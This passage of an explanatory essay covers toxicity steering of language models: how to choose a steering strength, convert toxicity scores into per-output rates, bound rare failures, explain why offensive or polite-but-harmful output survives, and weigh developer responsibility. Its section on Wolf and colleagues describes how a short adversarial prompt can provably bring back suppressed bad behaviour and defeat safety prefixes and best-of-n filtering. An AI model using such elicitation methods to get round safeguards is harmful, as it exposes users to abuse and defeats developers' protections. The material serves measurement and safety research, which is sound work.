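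3. **Measure quality as well as toxicity.** Record perplexity, relevance and accuracy on the product's real task, and have people read a sample. Repeat the runs, since a single one can mislead.
4. **Measure each group separately.** Use harmless prompts that mention different groups, and count refusals and changes of subject. For dialect, pairs of texts with the same meaning are best, rated by people who speak the dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) shows how to extract larger sets, of 10,000 tweets per dialect, from a public collection, but those tweets also differ in content.
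5. **Choose the weakest setting that meets every limit.** Then confirm it on prompts that played no part in the choice.
6. **Record the decision.** Note the strengths tested, the results for each group, the versions of the model and classifier, and who accepted the remaining risk. Repeat the tests whenever the model or classifier changes.

Sometimes no steering strength meets all of a developer's limits. In the PREADD results, a developer who allowed perplexity to rise by at most 10% could go no higher than a strength of 1, where average toxicity is 0.299. Getting average toxicity below 0.25 would require a strength of 3, where perplexity is 54% higher. A developer who insisted on both limits would need another method or a combination, such as weaker steering with an output filter. The record would then show that the developer knew of the conflict and how they resolved it, which matters in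 judging whether they are to blame for an output that got through.

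## Calculating how many offensive outputs remain

A developer who has chosen a method and a strength still needs to know how many offensive outputs to expect. Published toxicity probabilities are the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output in 25. A company usually sends each user a single answer, so these probabilities don't directly give the number it should expect.

### From prompts to single outputs

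Suppose every output has the same chance $p$ of being toxic, whatever the prompt. The chance that $n$ independent outputs are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$, so the toxicity probability over $n$ outputs is

$$\text{TP}_n = 1 - (1-p)^n \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p = 1 - (1 - \text{TP}_n)^{1/n}$$

In the 2021 comparison by Liu and colleagues, unsteered GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.520, so all 25 outputs were clean for 48% of prompts. The 25th root of 0.48 is about 0.971, so $p$, the chance that a single output is toxic, is about 2.9%. DExperts had a toxicity probability of 0.128, which gives a $p$ of about 0.55%. The table lists $p$ for other methods, along with the number of outputs at which the chance of at least one toxic output reaches 50%.

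| Model | Toxicity probability | Per-output rate | Toxic outputs per million | Outputs for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 2.9% | 28,900 | 24 |
| GPT-2 with further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 1.8% | 17,700 | 39 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.97% | 9,700 | 71 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | 0.55% | 5,500 | 127 |
| GeDi, rescored | 0.055 | 0.23% | 2,300 | 307 |
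| DExperts, rescored | 0.021 | 0.085% | 850 | 817 |

The last two rows use Deng and Raffel's figures from a later version of Perspective API. The new scores lower the estimated rate for DExperts by a factor of more than six, while DExperts itself had lowered GPT-2's rate by a factor of about five. A developer who quotes a number of toxic outputs per million therefore has to name the classifier and version used to measure it.

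All these rates also apply only to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Ordinary requests would probably lead to fewer toxic outputs.

### When some prompts are riskier than others

The assumption of equal risk is wrong. For GPT-2, the toxicity probabilities that Gehman and colleagues measured convert to an 8.1% chance that a single output is toxic when the prompt is toxic, and 2.6% when it is not. Risk also varies within each group. They found 327 prompts that drew at least one output with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher from every model they tested, including the detoxified ones.

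The rates in the table are too low because some prompts are riskier than others. After a prompt's first toxic output, further toxic outputs on the same prompt don't raise the toxicity probability. If we assume for simplicity that some prompts carry all the risk and the rest carry none, each row of the next table would produce the DExperts figure of 0.128.

| Share of prompts with any risk | Risk per output on those prompts | Average risk per output | Toxic outputs per million |
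|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 5,500 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 0.80% | 8,000 |
| 15% | 7.4% | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 13% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| 12.8% | 100% | 12.8% | 128,000 |

The true average can lie anywhere between the first row and the last. As $p$ grows, $1-(1-p)^n$ rises more and more slowly, so a mixture of high and low risks gives a lower toxicity probability than equal risks with the same average (Jensen's inequality). Unequal risks must therefore average more than 0.55% to reach 0.128, which makes 0.55% the lower limit.

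A direct count gives nearly the same minimum. Liu and colleagues drew 250,000 outputs from DExperts, 25 for each of 10,000 prompts. Of those prompts, 1,280 led to at least one toxic output, so at least 1,280 outputs, or 0.51%, were toxic. Any team that calculates a toxicity probability already has the scores to count every toxic output, and publishing that count would make the conversion unnecessary.

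One comparison suggests that the gap is real but moderate. Surana and colleagues directly counted a per-output rate of 4.2% for GPT-2 Small, which is above the minimum of 2.6% implied by the 2020 toxicity probability of 0.48. The comparison is loose because Perspective API changed between the two measurements and their sample may have included some toxic prompts.

If every user sends a different prompt, the average risk determines how many toxic outputs the company should expect in total, but it is a poor guide to any one user's risk. In the 13% row, most users could never get a toxic output, while someone who kept sending a risky prompt would have a 50% chance of getting at least one within five attempts.

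### How many outputs did PPLM get?

PPLM's toxicity probability of 0.17 in the 2020 study is harder to convert, because Gehman and colleagues give two different numbers of outputs per prompt. The caption to their results gives 25 for every method. The paper's text and the list of PPLM's settings in the appendix both give 10 for PPLM, so the caption is probably wrong.

With 10 outputs, PPLM's toxicity probability of 0.17 converts to about 1.8% per output, 29% below GPT-2's 2.6%. With 25 outputs, it would have converted to 0.74%, 71% below GPT-2. Accounting for the number of outputs may also change the ranking. Further training on non-toxic documents had a toxicity probability of 0.23 over 25 outputs, which is higher than PPLM's 0.17 but converts to only 1.0% per output.

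These conversions are a little unfair to PPLM. When risks are unequal, the formula underestimates the average more with 25 outputs than with 10, so GPT-2's true rate is probably further above 2.6% than PPLM's is above 1.8%. It is safer to put bounds on PPLM's score with 25 outputs per prompt. That score would be at least 0.17, its score with 10, because extra attempts can only add toxic outputs, and at most $1 - 0.83^{2.5}$, or about 0.37, by Jensen's inequality. Even the upper limit is below GPT-2's 0.48, so PPLM's set-up produced less toxic text, though whether it beat further training remains open.

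Some of the reduction may have come from differences in setup rather than from steering. Gehman and colleagues ran PPLM on GPT-2 Medium and let it choose only among the ten most likely tokens, while the other methods used GPT-2 Small and nucleus sampling. Model size probably mattered little, because the two unsteered models had the same toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts. But limiting the choice of tokens can itself exclude offensive words, and nobody ran unsteered GPT-2 with that limit.

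Liu and colleagues did give PPLM 25 outputs per prompt, and they found almost no effect. Because they used only 1,000 prompts, their figure of 0.518 could be off by about 0.03 in either direction, which could hide a small effect but not a fall to 0.37. Their step size was ten times larger than the one in the 2020 study, so weak steering probably doesn't explain the result. They also used nucleus sampling and a larger GPT-2, and either difference might matter. These two studies don't give developers a reliable rate for PPLM.

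### A replication with no toxic outputs

In 2026 Surana and colleagues repeated the DExperts experiment on GPT-2 Small, using the original team's released guides and a strength of 1.5 instead of 2. With one continuation per prompt, the toxic share fell from 4.2% to zero, which they describe as a safety rate of 100%.

This can be consistent with the original toxicity probability of 0.128, because each prompt had 25 chances to produce a toxic output in the original test and only one in the replication. If 0.55% of outputs were toxic, a sample of 100 would contain none 58% of the time. The rescored rate of 0.085% is a fairer comparison, because the replication also used a later version of Perspective API. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain no toxic outputs 43% of the time. Finding none would be surprising only in a sample of about 3,500 or more.

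Surana and colleagues don't state their sample sizes, saying only that three team members divided a subset of RealToxicityPrompts among themselves. The baseline of 4.2% would fit a sample as small as 24, with one toxic output. The real sample was presumably much larger, since they mention that Perspective API usage limits stretched the scoring over a long period. Without the sample sizes, a reader can't tell whether "100%" rules out a rate of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

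They then tested DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, which express prejudice without slurs, and 98.5% of the outputs were safe. They call the drop from 100% a "robustness gap". If each test had 200 outputs, the drop would be three toxic outputs against none, which could easily be chance. If each had 2,000, it would be 30 against none, which chance would explain very poorly. They didn't run unsteered GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so the result doesn't show how much DExperts helped there. The true share of offensive outputs may well be above 1.5%, because Perspective API often misses this kind of hate.

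The average time per output also rose from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds on the ToxiGen prompts. Surana and colleagues suggest that DExperts does more work on difficult prompts and still performs worse. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens per output instead of 20. DExperts does about the same calculation for every token, so generating 50% more tokens would take about 3.0 seconds.

### What a clean test can rule out

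A test with no toxic outputs doesn't show that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. The usual 95% limit is the rate $p$ at which the chance of $n$ clean outputs in a row falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no toxic outputs, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of outputs tested. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean outputs, the rate could still be as high as 3%. After 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 toxic outputs per million. To show that fewer than one output in 100,000 is toxic, a developer would need about 300,000 clean outputs in a row. If the test finds one toxic output, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3.

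The rule of three assumes that outputs are independent. A developer who draws 25 outputs for each of 40 prompts has 1,000 outputs but only 40 prompts. If the risk is concentrated in 2% of prompts, a random set of 40 has a 45% chance of missing them all, however many outputs the developer draws. When toxic outputs cluster on certain prompts, counting prompts is safer than counting outputs. For example, TIDE left no toxic outputs on about 1,200 hard prompts at a temperature of 1.0, so up to 0.25% of similar prompts could still lead to one within 25 attempts.

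The classifier's misses raise the limit further. If it catches a share $h$ of toxic outputs and flags none of the $n$ outputs tested, the upper limit on the true rate is about $3/(hn)$. With a catch rate of 50%, which is realistic for implicit hate, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% even if none of 1,000 outputs is flagged. This limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

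### Hate and harassment in ordinary use

Developers usually test chat models on prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates on hard prompts and in ordinary use for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The hard prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. To measure the rate in ordinary use, another model graded replies from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations.

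| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in ordinary use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 per 100,000 replies | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 per 100,000 replies | 331 |

Multiplying the hard-prompt rate for harassment by the number of replies would overestimate the total more than 300-fold. Even at the ordinary rates, a million replies would include about 390 hateful and 630 harassing ones. The rate of hateful replies was 11.4 per 100,000 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1 and 17.8 for GPT-5.2, so one version's rate doesn't reliably predict the next version's.

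These figures leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A company with such a product would have to measure its own rate. OpenAI's categories also differ from Perspective API's definition of toxicity, so the figures don't show how GPT-5.4 compares with a steered GPT-2.

OpenAI wants to know such rates before it releases a model. Williams and colleagues took conversations with the previous model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. For GPT-5.4, this simulation predicted 25.1 hateful and 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000, but the actual rates were about 1.6 and 1.7 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. But when the rate of a disallowed kind of content changed by a factor of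 at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

Developers without such records can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts would be accurate enough for a company that only needs to know whether to expect ten or a thousand offensive replies a month.

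The team also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. By the rule of three, 700,000 clean replies would put an upper limit of about 0.4 per 100,000 on the rate. Their threshold was higher, at 2.9 per 100,000, or about 20 appearances on average in the audit. They set it there because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new problems at once. A developer who relies on reviewers to notice unfamiliar kinds of abuse should make similar allowances.

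### Estimating rates too low to sample

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Several teams have therefore adapted methods that engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents. None has yet measured how much offensive output remains after detoxification, but a developer could apply the same methods to a steered model.

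Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five chat models and showed how much checking only one reply per request can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% had led to at least one. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

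Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They steered the model's activations towards harmful replies, drew samples from this unsafe version, and corrected for the steering afterwards. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the sampled replies, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

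Suppose the original model writes a certain insult once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version writes it once in ten. In 500 replies sampled from the unsafe version, the insult would appear about 50 times. Each appearance counts as only a thousandth of a harmful reply, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to write it. The estimate is therefore $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding the insult in 500 replies. In experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

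The method needs access to the model's internals, and it can miss harmful replies that the unsafe version rarely writes. Its lowest estimates are also impossible to check by sampling replies and counting the harmful ones. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's rate of harmful replies at five in a trillion. Even 10,000 clean replies would show only that the rate was below about three in 10,000.

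Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter more than the precision of any one estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, none of them meant to get around the safeguards. For one request about gender, the riskiest paraphrase raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about one in seven million to one in 700. A developer who tests only one wording of each prompt may miss most of the risk.

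They also mistakenly treat an average of one harmful output a day as a near-certainty of at least one each day. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful output that day is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. Multiplying the rate by the number of outputs gives the expected count, which approximates the chance of at least one only when it is much smaller than 1.

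Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast the risk in a much larger number of queries. If query $i$ has its own risk $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

A few queries can account for most of the chance of a failure. With 1,000 queries that each carry a risk of 0.001%, the chance of at least one failure is about 1%. Replacing just one of them with a query that fails 10% of the time raises it to 11%. Jones and colleagues therefore focused on the riskiest queries. They estimated the risk of every query in the test, fitted a line to the ten highest risks on a transformed scale, and extended it to predict the highest risk in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous requests were within a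 factor of ten of the true value. Each forecast relies on only ten queries and assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in models that reveal only their text. The method finds the worst tenth of the outputs, searches near the prompts that produced them for worse ones, and repeats. If a tenth of the outputs pass each of four stages, the final failure has a probability of one in 10,000. In tests on overlong and repetitive replies, this took as few as 200 queries. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often users would see a failure. Applying the method to offensive text would require a score that measures how offensive an output is, which Perspective API's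 score does not.

Any of these methods can return an estimate of zero simply because the search found nothing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied this problem in very small models, where they could compare estimates with known probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted for much more. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release usually has reason to prefer the overestimate.

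## Why offensive outputs survive steering

Steered models still write offensive text for several reasons. Stronger steering helps with only some of them, so a developer should find out why an output got through before raising the strength.

### Reweighting leaves every word possible

Most steering methods, including DExperts, multiply each token's probability by a positive number and then rescale the results. This never reduces a positive probability to zero, so any token the model could generate before steering can still appear afterwards. The same is true of whole texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

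Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such a change "support-preserving". A model's support is the set of outputs it has any chance of producing. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ after prompt $x$, and $P'$ is the probability after the change, then

$$P(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P'(y \mid x) > 0$$

Dutt and colleagues argue that much safety training also works this way. Not every steering method fits the definition, though, because DetoxiGen can set a token's probability to exactly zero, as can nucleus sampling.

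Dutt and colleagues also argue that any filter limited to a fixed number of queries to the model will let some harm through. As worded, this is too strong, because a filter could return the same apology to every prompt. The claim holds for a filter that must return one of the model's drafts, because they could all be harmful. But if half the drafts for a prompt are harmful, the chance that 64 in a row will be harmful is less than one in a billion billion, which is too small to matter.

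In their experiments, a filter chose the draft with the fewest signs of risk from up to 64. For a small Llama model, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% with one draft to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. They describe both rates as levelling off above zero. That fits the Llama model, but between 16 and 64 drafts Nemotron's rate was still falling by about 13% with each doubling, compared with 16% up to 16 drafts. The prompts were mostly requests for dangerous help, and a keyword rule decided which answers were harmful, so these figures don't apply directly to offensive language.

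### Banning words does not ban offence

Banning offensive tokens sets their probability to zero, but word filters have done little to reduce toxicity. Schick and colleagues point out that a model can easily write biased text using only words that are harmless by themselves. Many of these words are too useful to ban. The 403-entry ban list they tested already includes ordinary phrases such as "tied up" and "make me some".

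*From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes a Twitter bot that swapped names between real news headlines. All its words came from newspapers, so it had no vocabulary of its own to filter. But when it put a male actor's name in a headline praising a woman's red-carpet dress, the result could read as a joke about transgender people. The bot's maker, Darius Kazemi, responded by blocking swaps between men and women. The rule worked because it covered a combination of words, but such a rule is only practical for a program that does one simple thing.

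Making the list long enough to try to prevent every bad combination of words also blocks a great deal of harmless text. In 2016 Coca-Cola let people add their own text to animated images and used a word filter to protect its brand. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the filter and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the blocked words were offensive alone, but, as Veale notes, many could form part of an attack on the company or a racist insult.

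### Judging a text before it is finished

Methods that adjust token probabilities must score each word before the rest of the sentence exists. Schick and colleagues call their method "greedy" for this reason. It may penalise a word that the rest of the sentence would have made harmless, or allow a harmless word that leads to an offensive ending. Beam search, which extends several unfinished versions of a text and compares them as they grow, helps to some extent. FUDGE and RAD are designed to predict the ending, but they have little information to use early in a sentence.

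Suppose a model opens 30% of its sentences with a certain phrase, and a third of those sentences reach a point where every likely next word completes an insult. If the phrase is equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments, DExperts won't make it less likely. By the time the guides' predictions differ, only words that complete an insult are left to choose from, so 10% of all sentences end in an insult at any steering strength.

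Even the finished text may not be enough to judge whether a message will offend. Veale describes a bot that searched Twitter for people who had misspelled "sneak peek" and sent them a polite correction. Many of them were annoyed, and one called it a "spelling fascist". Another bot sent plot spoilers to people who were likely to watch a film. In both cases the offence came from who received the message and when, and a steering method usually lacks that information.

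Recognising offensive text can also require background knowledge. In 2018 the comedian Roseanne Barr lost a television show over a tweet about a woman of colour whom the Obama administration had appointed. The tweet contained no slur and gave only the woman's initials. To see why it was racist, a reader had to recognise the initials and know the history of Barr's comparison.

The standard test removes even more context because it scores each continuation without its prompt. Some text that steering appears to have made safe may therefore complete an insult that the prompt began.

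### Prompts with one likely ending

The risk is also concentrated in certain prompts. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led each of their five unsteered models to produce at least one output with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher. Of these, 327 also led every steered model to produce such an output.

The count of 327 prompts probably leaves out PPLM for most of them. PPLM was run on only 10,000 of the roughly 99,000 prompts, and a random sample of that size would contain about 124 of the 1,225. Unless PPLM's prompts were chosen in some other way, it can't have failed on all 327.

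Many of the 1,225 hard prompts were toxic themselves. Others seemed harmless but contained an opening quotation mark or the first half of a set phrase, such as "full of". At least 10% of all the hard prompts came from unreliable news sites or from forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined.

Gehman and colleagues don't explain why innocent-looking prompts led to so much offensive output. An opening quotation mark usually introduces someone's speech, which is often cruder than the writing around it. The first half of a set phrase has few natural endings, and if the usual one is offensive, the model will assign it most of the probability.

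Steering has much less effect when an offensive ending is almost certain. In the table, steering is assumed to divide the odds of an offensive output by 36, as in the earlier DExperts example at a strength of 2.

| Chance of an offensive output before steering | After steering | At least one in 25 outputs, before | At least one in 25 outputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 93% | 7% |
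| 50% | 2.7% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 99% | 73% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At strength 2, steering nearly eliminates offensive output on the first prompt, but the output on the last prompt is still offensive 73% of the time. Doubling the strength to 4 would lower that to about 7%, but it would also distort the model's ordinary writing. Adjusting the steering for each prompt may work better, as TIDE's results on almost the same set of hard prompts suggest.

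### Hate without slurs

A steering model can detect only the kinds of toxicity in its training examples. The anti-expert in DExperts was trained on online comments that people had marked as toxic, much of it openly abusive. Surana and colleagues think this is why 1.5% of their steered outputs on ToxiGen prompts were still toxic. These outputs included stereotypes presented as facts or statistics, coded language, and apparent compliments that implied something demeaning.

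To collect implicit hate on a large scale for *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half harmless, by showing it examples of each. Because both halves mention the same groups, a classifier can't do well by treating a group's name as a sign of hate. To check that the hate was implicit, the researchers searched the statements for words on a public list of profanities. Only 1.8% of all the statements contained one, and among the toxic statements the share was at most about 6% for any group, so a filter based on that list would miss nearly all the toxic ones.

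Hartvigsen and colleagues tested two classifiers that had not been trained on ToxiGen, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on statements that people had checked. Given a toxic statement and a harmless one, each scored the toxic one higher only 57% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. After further training on ToxiGen, HateBERT did so 96% of the time and RoBERTa 93%.

The improvement was much smaller on hateful text that people had written. On three such datasets, HateBERT's results rose from 60% to 71%, 60% to 67% and 47% to 66%, and RoBERTa's gains were mostly smaller. A new anti-expert trained on ToxiGen, as Surana and colleagues suggest, would probably recognise more implicit hate. But judging by these results, it would do best on text resembling ToxiGen and still miss a lot elsewhere.

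Another experiment by Hartvigsen and colleagues shows what can happen when a classifier with this weakness steers a model. For each of 62 toxic prompts, GPT-3 wrote one statement normally and another while the software favoured words that HateBERT rated as harmless, which is roughly what a detoxification method does. The steering partly worked, lowering people's average harm rating from 3.75 to 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the share of statements they judged toxic from 68% to 40%.

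For 63 harmless prompts, the researchers steered in the opposite direction. Across both sets, HateBERT misjudged 26% of the steered statements and 17% of the ordinary ones. With 125 statements of each type, that difference could be chance. But it is expected, because steering by a classifier removes offence that the classifier recognises, so the classifier misses a larger share of the offence that remains.

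If the scorer has the same weakness, the test will overstate how well steering works. Suppose 4% of a model's outputs are openly abusive and another 2% are politely hateful, and steering removes nine-tenths of the open abuse but none of the polite hate. The true rate of offensive outputs falls from 6% to 2.4%, a reduction of 60%. With a scorer that catches 90% of open abuse but only 20% of polite hate, the measured rate would fall from 4% to 0.76%, a reduction of 81%. Five-sixths of the remaining offensive outputs would be politely hateful, and stronger steering of the same kind wouldn't remove them.

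This may have happened in the ToxiGen test of DExperts, because Jigsaw released the comments the guides were trained on and built Perspective API, which scored the outputs.

### Polite text that is unsafe

Some harmful text isn't toxic under the usual definition. The headline-swapping bot that Veale describes once reported that Miss World had attacked a Nigerian village and killed dozens of people. Another of its headlines said a politician "opens up to third-party developers", suggesting that the politician took money for access. Most readers would have recognised these as jokes, but a chatbot that made such claims in a serious answer would be falsely accusing real people. Neither headline contains anything rude, so steering against toxicity would leave both almost unchanged.

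Dangerous advice can be polite. In Dutt and colleagues' tests, many of the harmful answers that got through the filters had an educational tone or gave usable instructions with a disclaimer. A friendly reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine would also get a toxicity score near zero.

Praising a whole group for a supposed talent can still harm its members, so Hartvigsen and colleagues asked their annotators to mark positive stereotypes separately. Steering could in principle make such stereotypes more common, because a model that is less likely to express a prejudice rudely may express it politely instead.

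Steering more strongly against toxicity alone can't fix these failures. Developers have to check accusations and medical advice for accuracy, which requires different training data and tests.

### Can some prompt always bring the behaviour back?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that reducing unwanted behaviour without removing it can't protect a model from someone who is determined to bring it out. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

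$$P = w P_{-} + (1 - w) P_{+}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the badly behaved part, $P_{-}$, before the model receives any prompt. A prompt can change this share, because a language model uses the text so far to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The first assumption is that the average score of $P_{-}$ never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The second is that the two parts continue to differ by at least $d$ per sentence, measured by KL divergence.

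Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any small number $\varepsilon$, some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

$$n = \frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Because $w$ appears inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. From experiments with Llama models, the researchers estimate that $\ln(1/w)$ is between 18 and 30, so $w$ is between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They put $d$ between 5 and 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add at most a sentence and a half.

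Wolf and colleagues extend the proof to two common safeguards. If the developer puts a safety prefix before the user's text, the required prompt grows in proportion to the prefix's length. In a test on Llama 2's chat version, a default prefix delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. If the software instead draws several replies and returns the best, the extra length is only the logarithm of the number of replies divided by $d$, which is less than a third of a sentence for four replies.

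The proof depends on strong assumptions. The badly behaved part of the model has to behave badly after every possible prompt, and a real model may not divide so neatly. Nobody can extract such a part, so the researchers substituted a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly. They tested agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not toxicity in general. The guarantee covers only the next sentence and assumes that every sentence has a single correct score, although people often disagree about what is offensive.

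The theorem also doesn't establish how often an ordinary user would come across such a prompt. A model could satisfy all the theorem's assumptions and still write offensive text only once in ten million everyday conversations. The result matters most for products open to people who deliberately look for failures.

Wolf and colleagues did not study activation steering, but they recommend methods of this kind because such methods control the model while it runs. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) gives a more hopeful theoretical result for them. Within its framework, activation steering can guarantee good behaviour, but it makes the model less helpful. The improvement in behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the change to the activations, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square, which favours mild steering. Since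 a finite change to the activations can't make any token impossible, the guarantee presumably concerns average behaviour, not every output.

Training can also target the rare bad outputs directly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, which searches during training for outputs that score badly and lowers their probability. In the paper's experiments, it achieved a better balance between average quality and rare failures than standard methods, and the resulting models were harder to provoke into bad outputs. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, such training may reduce $w$, but the theorem would still apply unless $w$ reached zero.

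Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length would protect a model if it were shorter than the prompt needed to elicit unwanted output. But they estimate that such a prompt takes only a few sentences, and few chatbots could be useful with a limit that short.

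## Whether the remaining outputs can be attributed to the developers

Suppose a company steers its chatbot as strongly as it can while keeping the text usable. In tests, 0.5% of single replies are still offensive, close to the rate implied by the original scores for DExperts. The company releases the chatbot anyway, and when a user asks for help with a cover letter, the reply calls her worthless. She may wonder whether the company thinks so, and whether it owes her anything.

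### Two senses of attribution

Attributing the insult to the developers can mean treating it as if they had said it to her themselves. It can also mean that they must answer for it, whatever they think of her. When a waiter insults a guest, the restaurant's owner hasn't expressed contempt for anyone, but the guest can fairly expect the owner to explain what happened and put it right.

A person can also be answerable for something without being to blame for it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, describes an answerable person as someone whom others can reasonably ask to give reasons for what they did. The person may answer that they took every reasonable care, and if that is true, they are not to blame. Developers may therefore have to answer for a model's insult even when it was not their fault.

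### Causing, controlling, foreseeing and intending

Whether someone is responsible for a harm usually depends on whether they caused it, controlled it, foresaw it or intended it. The company meets these conditions to different degrees:

- **Causing.** The company built the chatbot and offered it to the public. Its software draws each token at random, but chance is a poor excuse for someone who runs a lottery in which one ticket in 200 carries an insult.
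- **Controlling.** The company could not choose which replies would be offensive. It could change how many there were, by adding an output filter for example, and it could have decided not to release the chatbot.
- **Foreseeing.** Nobody at the company knew that this user would get an insult. But at a rate of 0.5%, at least one offensive reply in 1,000 is almost certain, and in a million replies the company should expect about 5,000.
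- **Intending.** The company did not want the insult and worked to prevent it.

Philosophers disagree about how many of these conditions responsibility requires. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, requires both knowledge of the relevant facts and control, meaning the ability to choose freely among alternatives. For answerability, Kiener thinks it is enough that a person caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

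Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who hits a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver told the parents that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them. He owes them at least an account of what happened. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason persists as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

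Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. His condition also applies only to people who had a duty to guard against the harm. A company that offers a chatbot to the public plausibly has a duty not to let it insult them. The duty is less clear for a researcher who publishes a base model for other researchers and warns them that it writes offensive text.

### The argument from prevention

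The developers might argue that words express someone's attitude only if that person meant them or stands behind them. They could add that they steered the model at full strength and accepted less fluent text to keep insults out, so any insult that gets through is the opposite of what they wanted to say.

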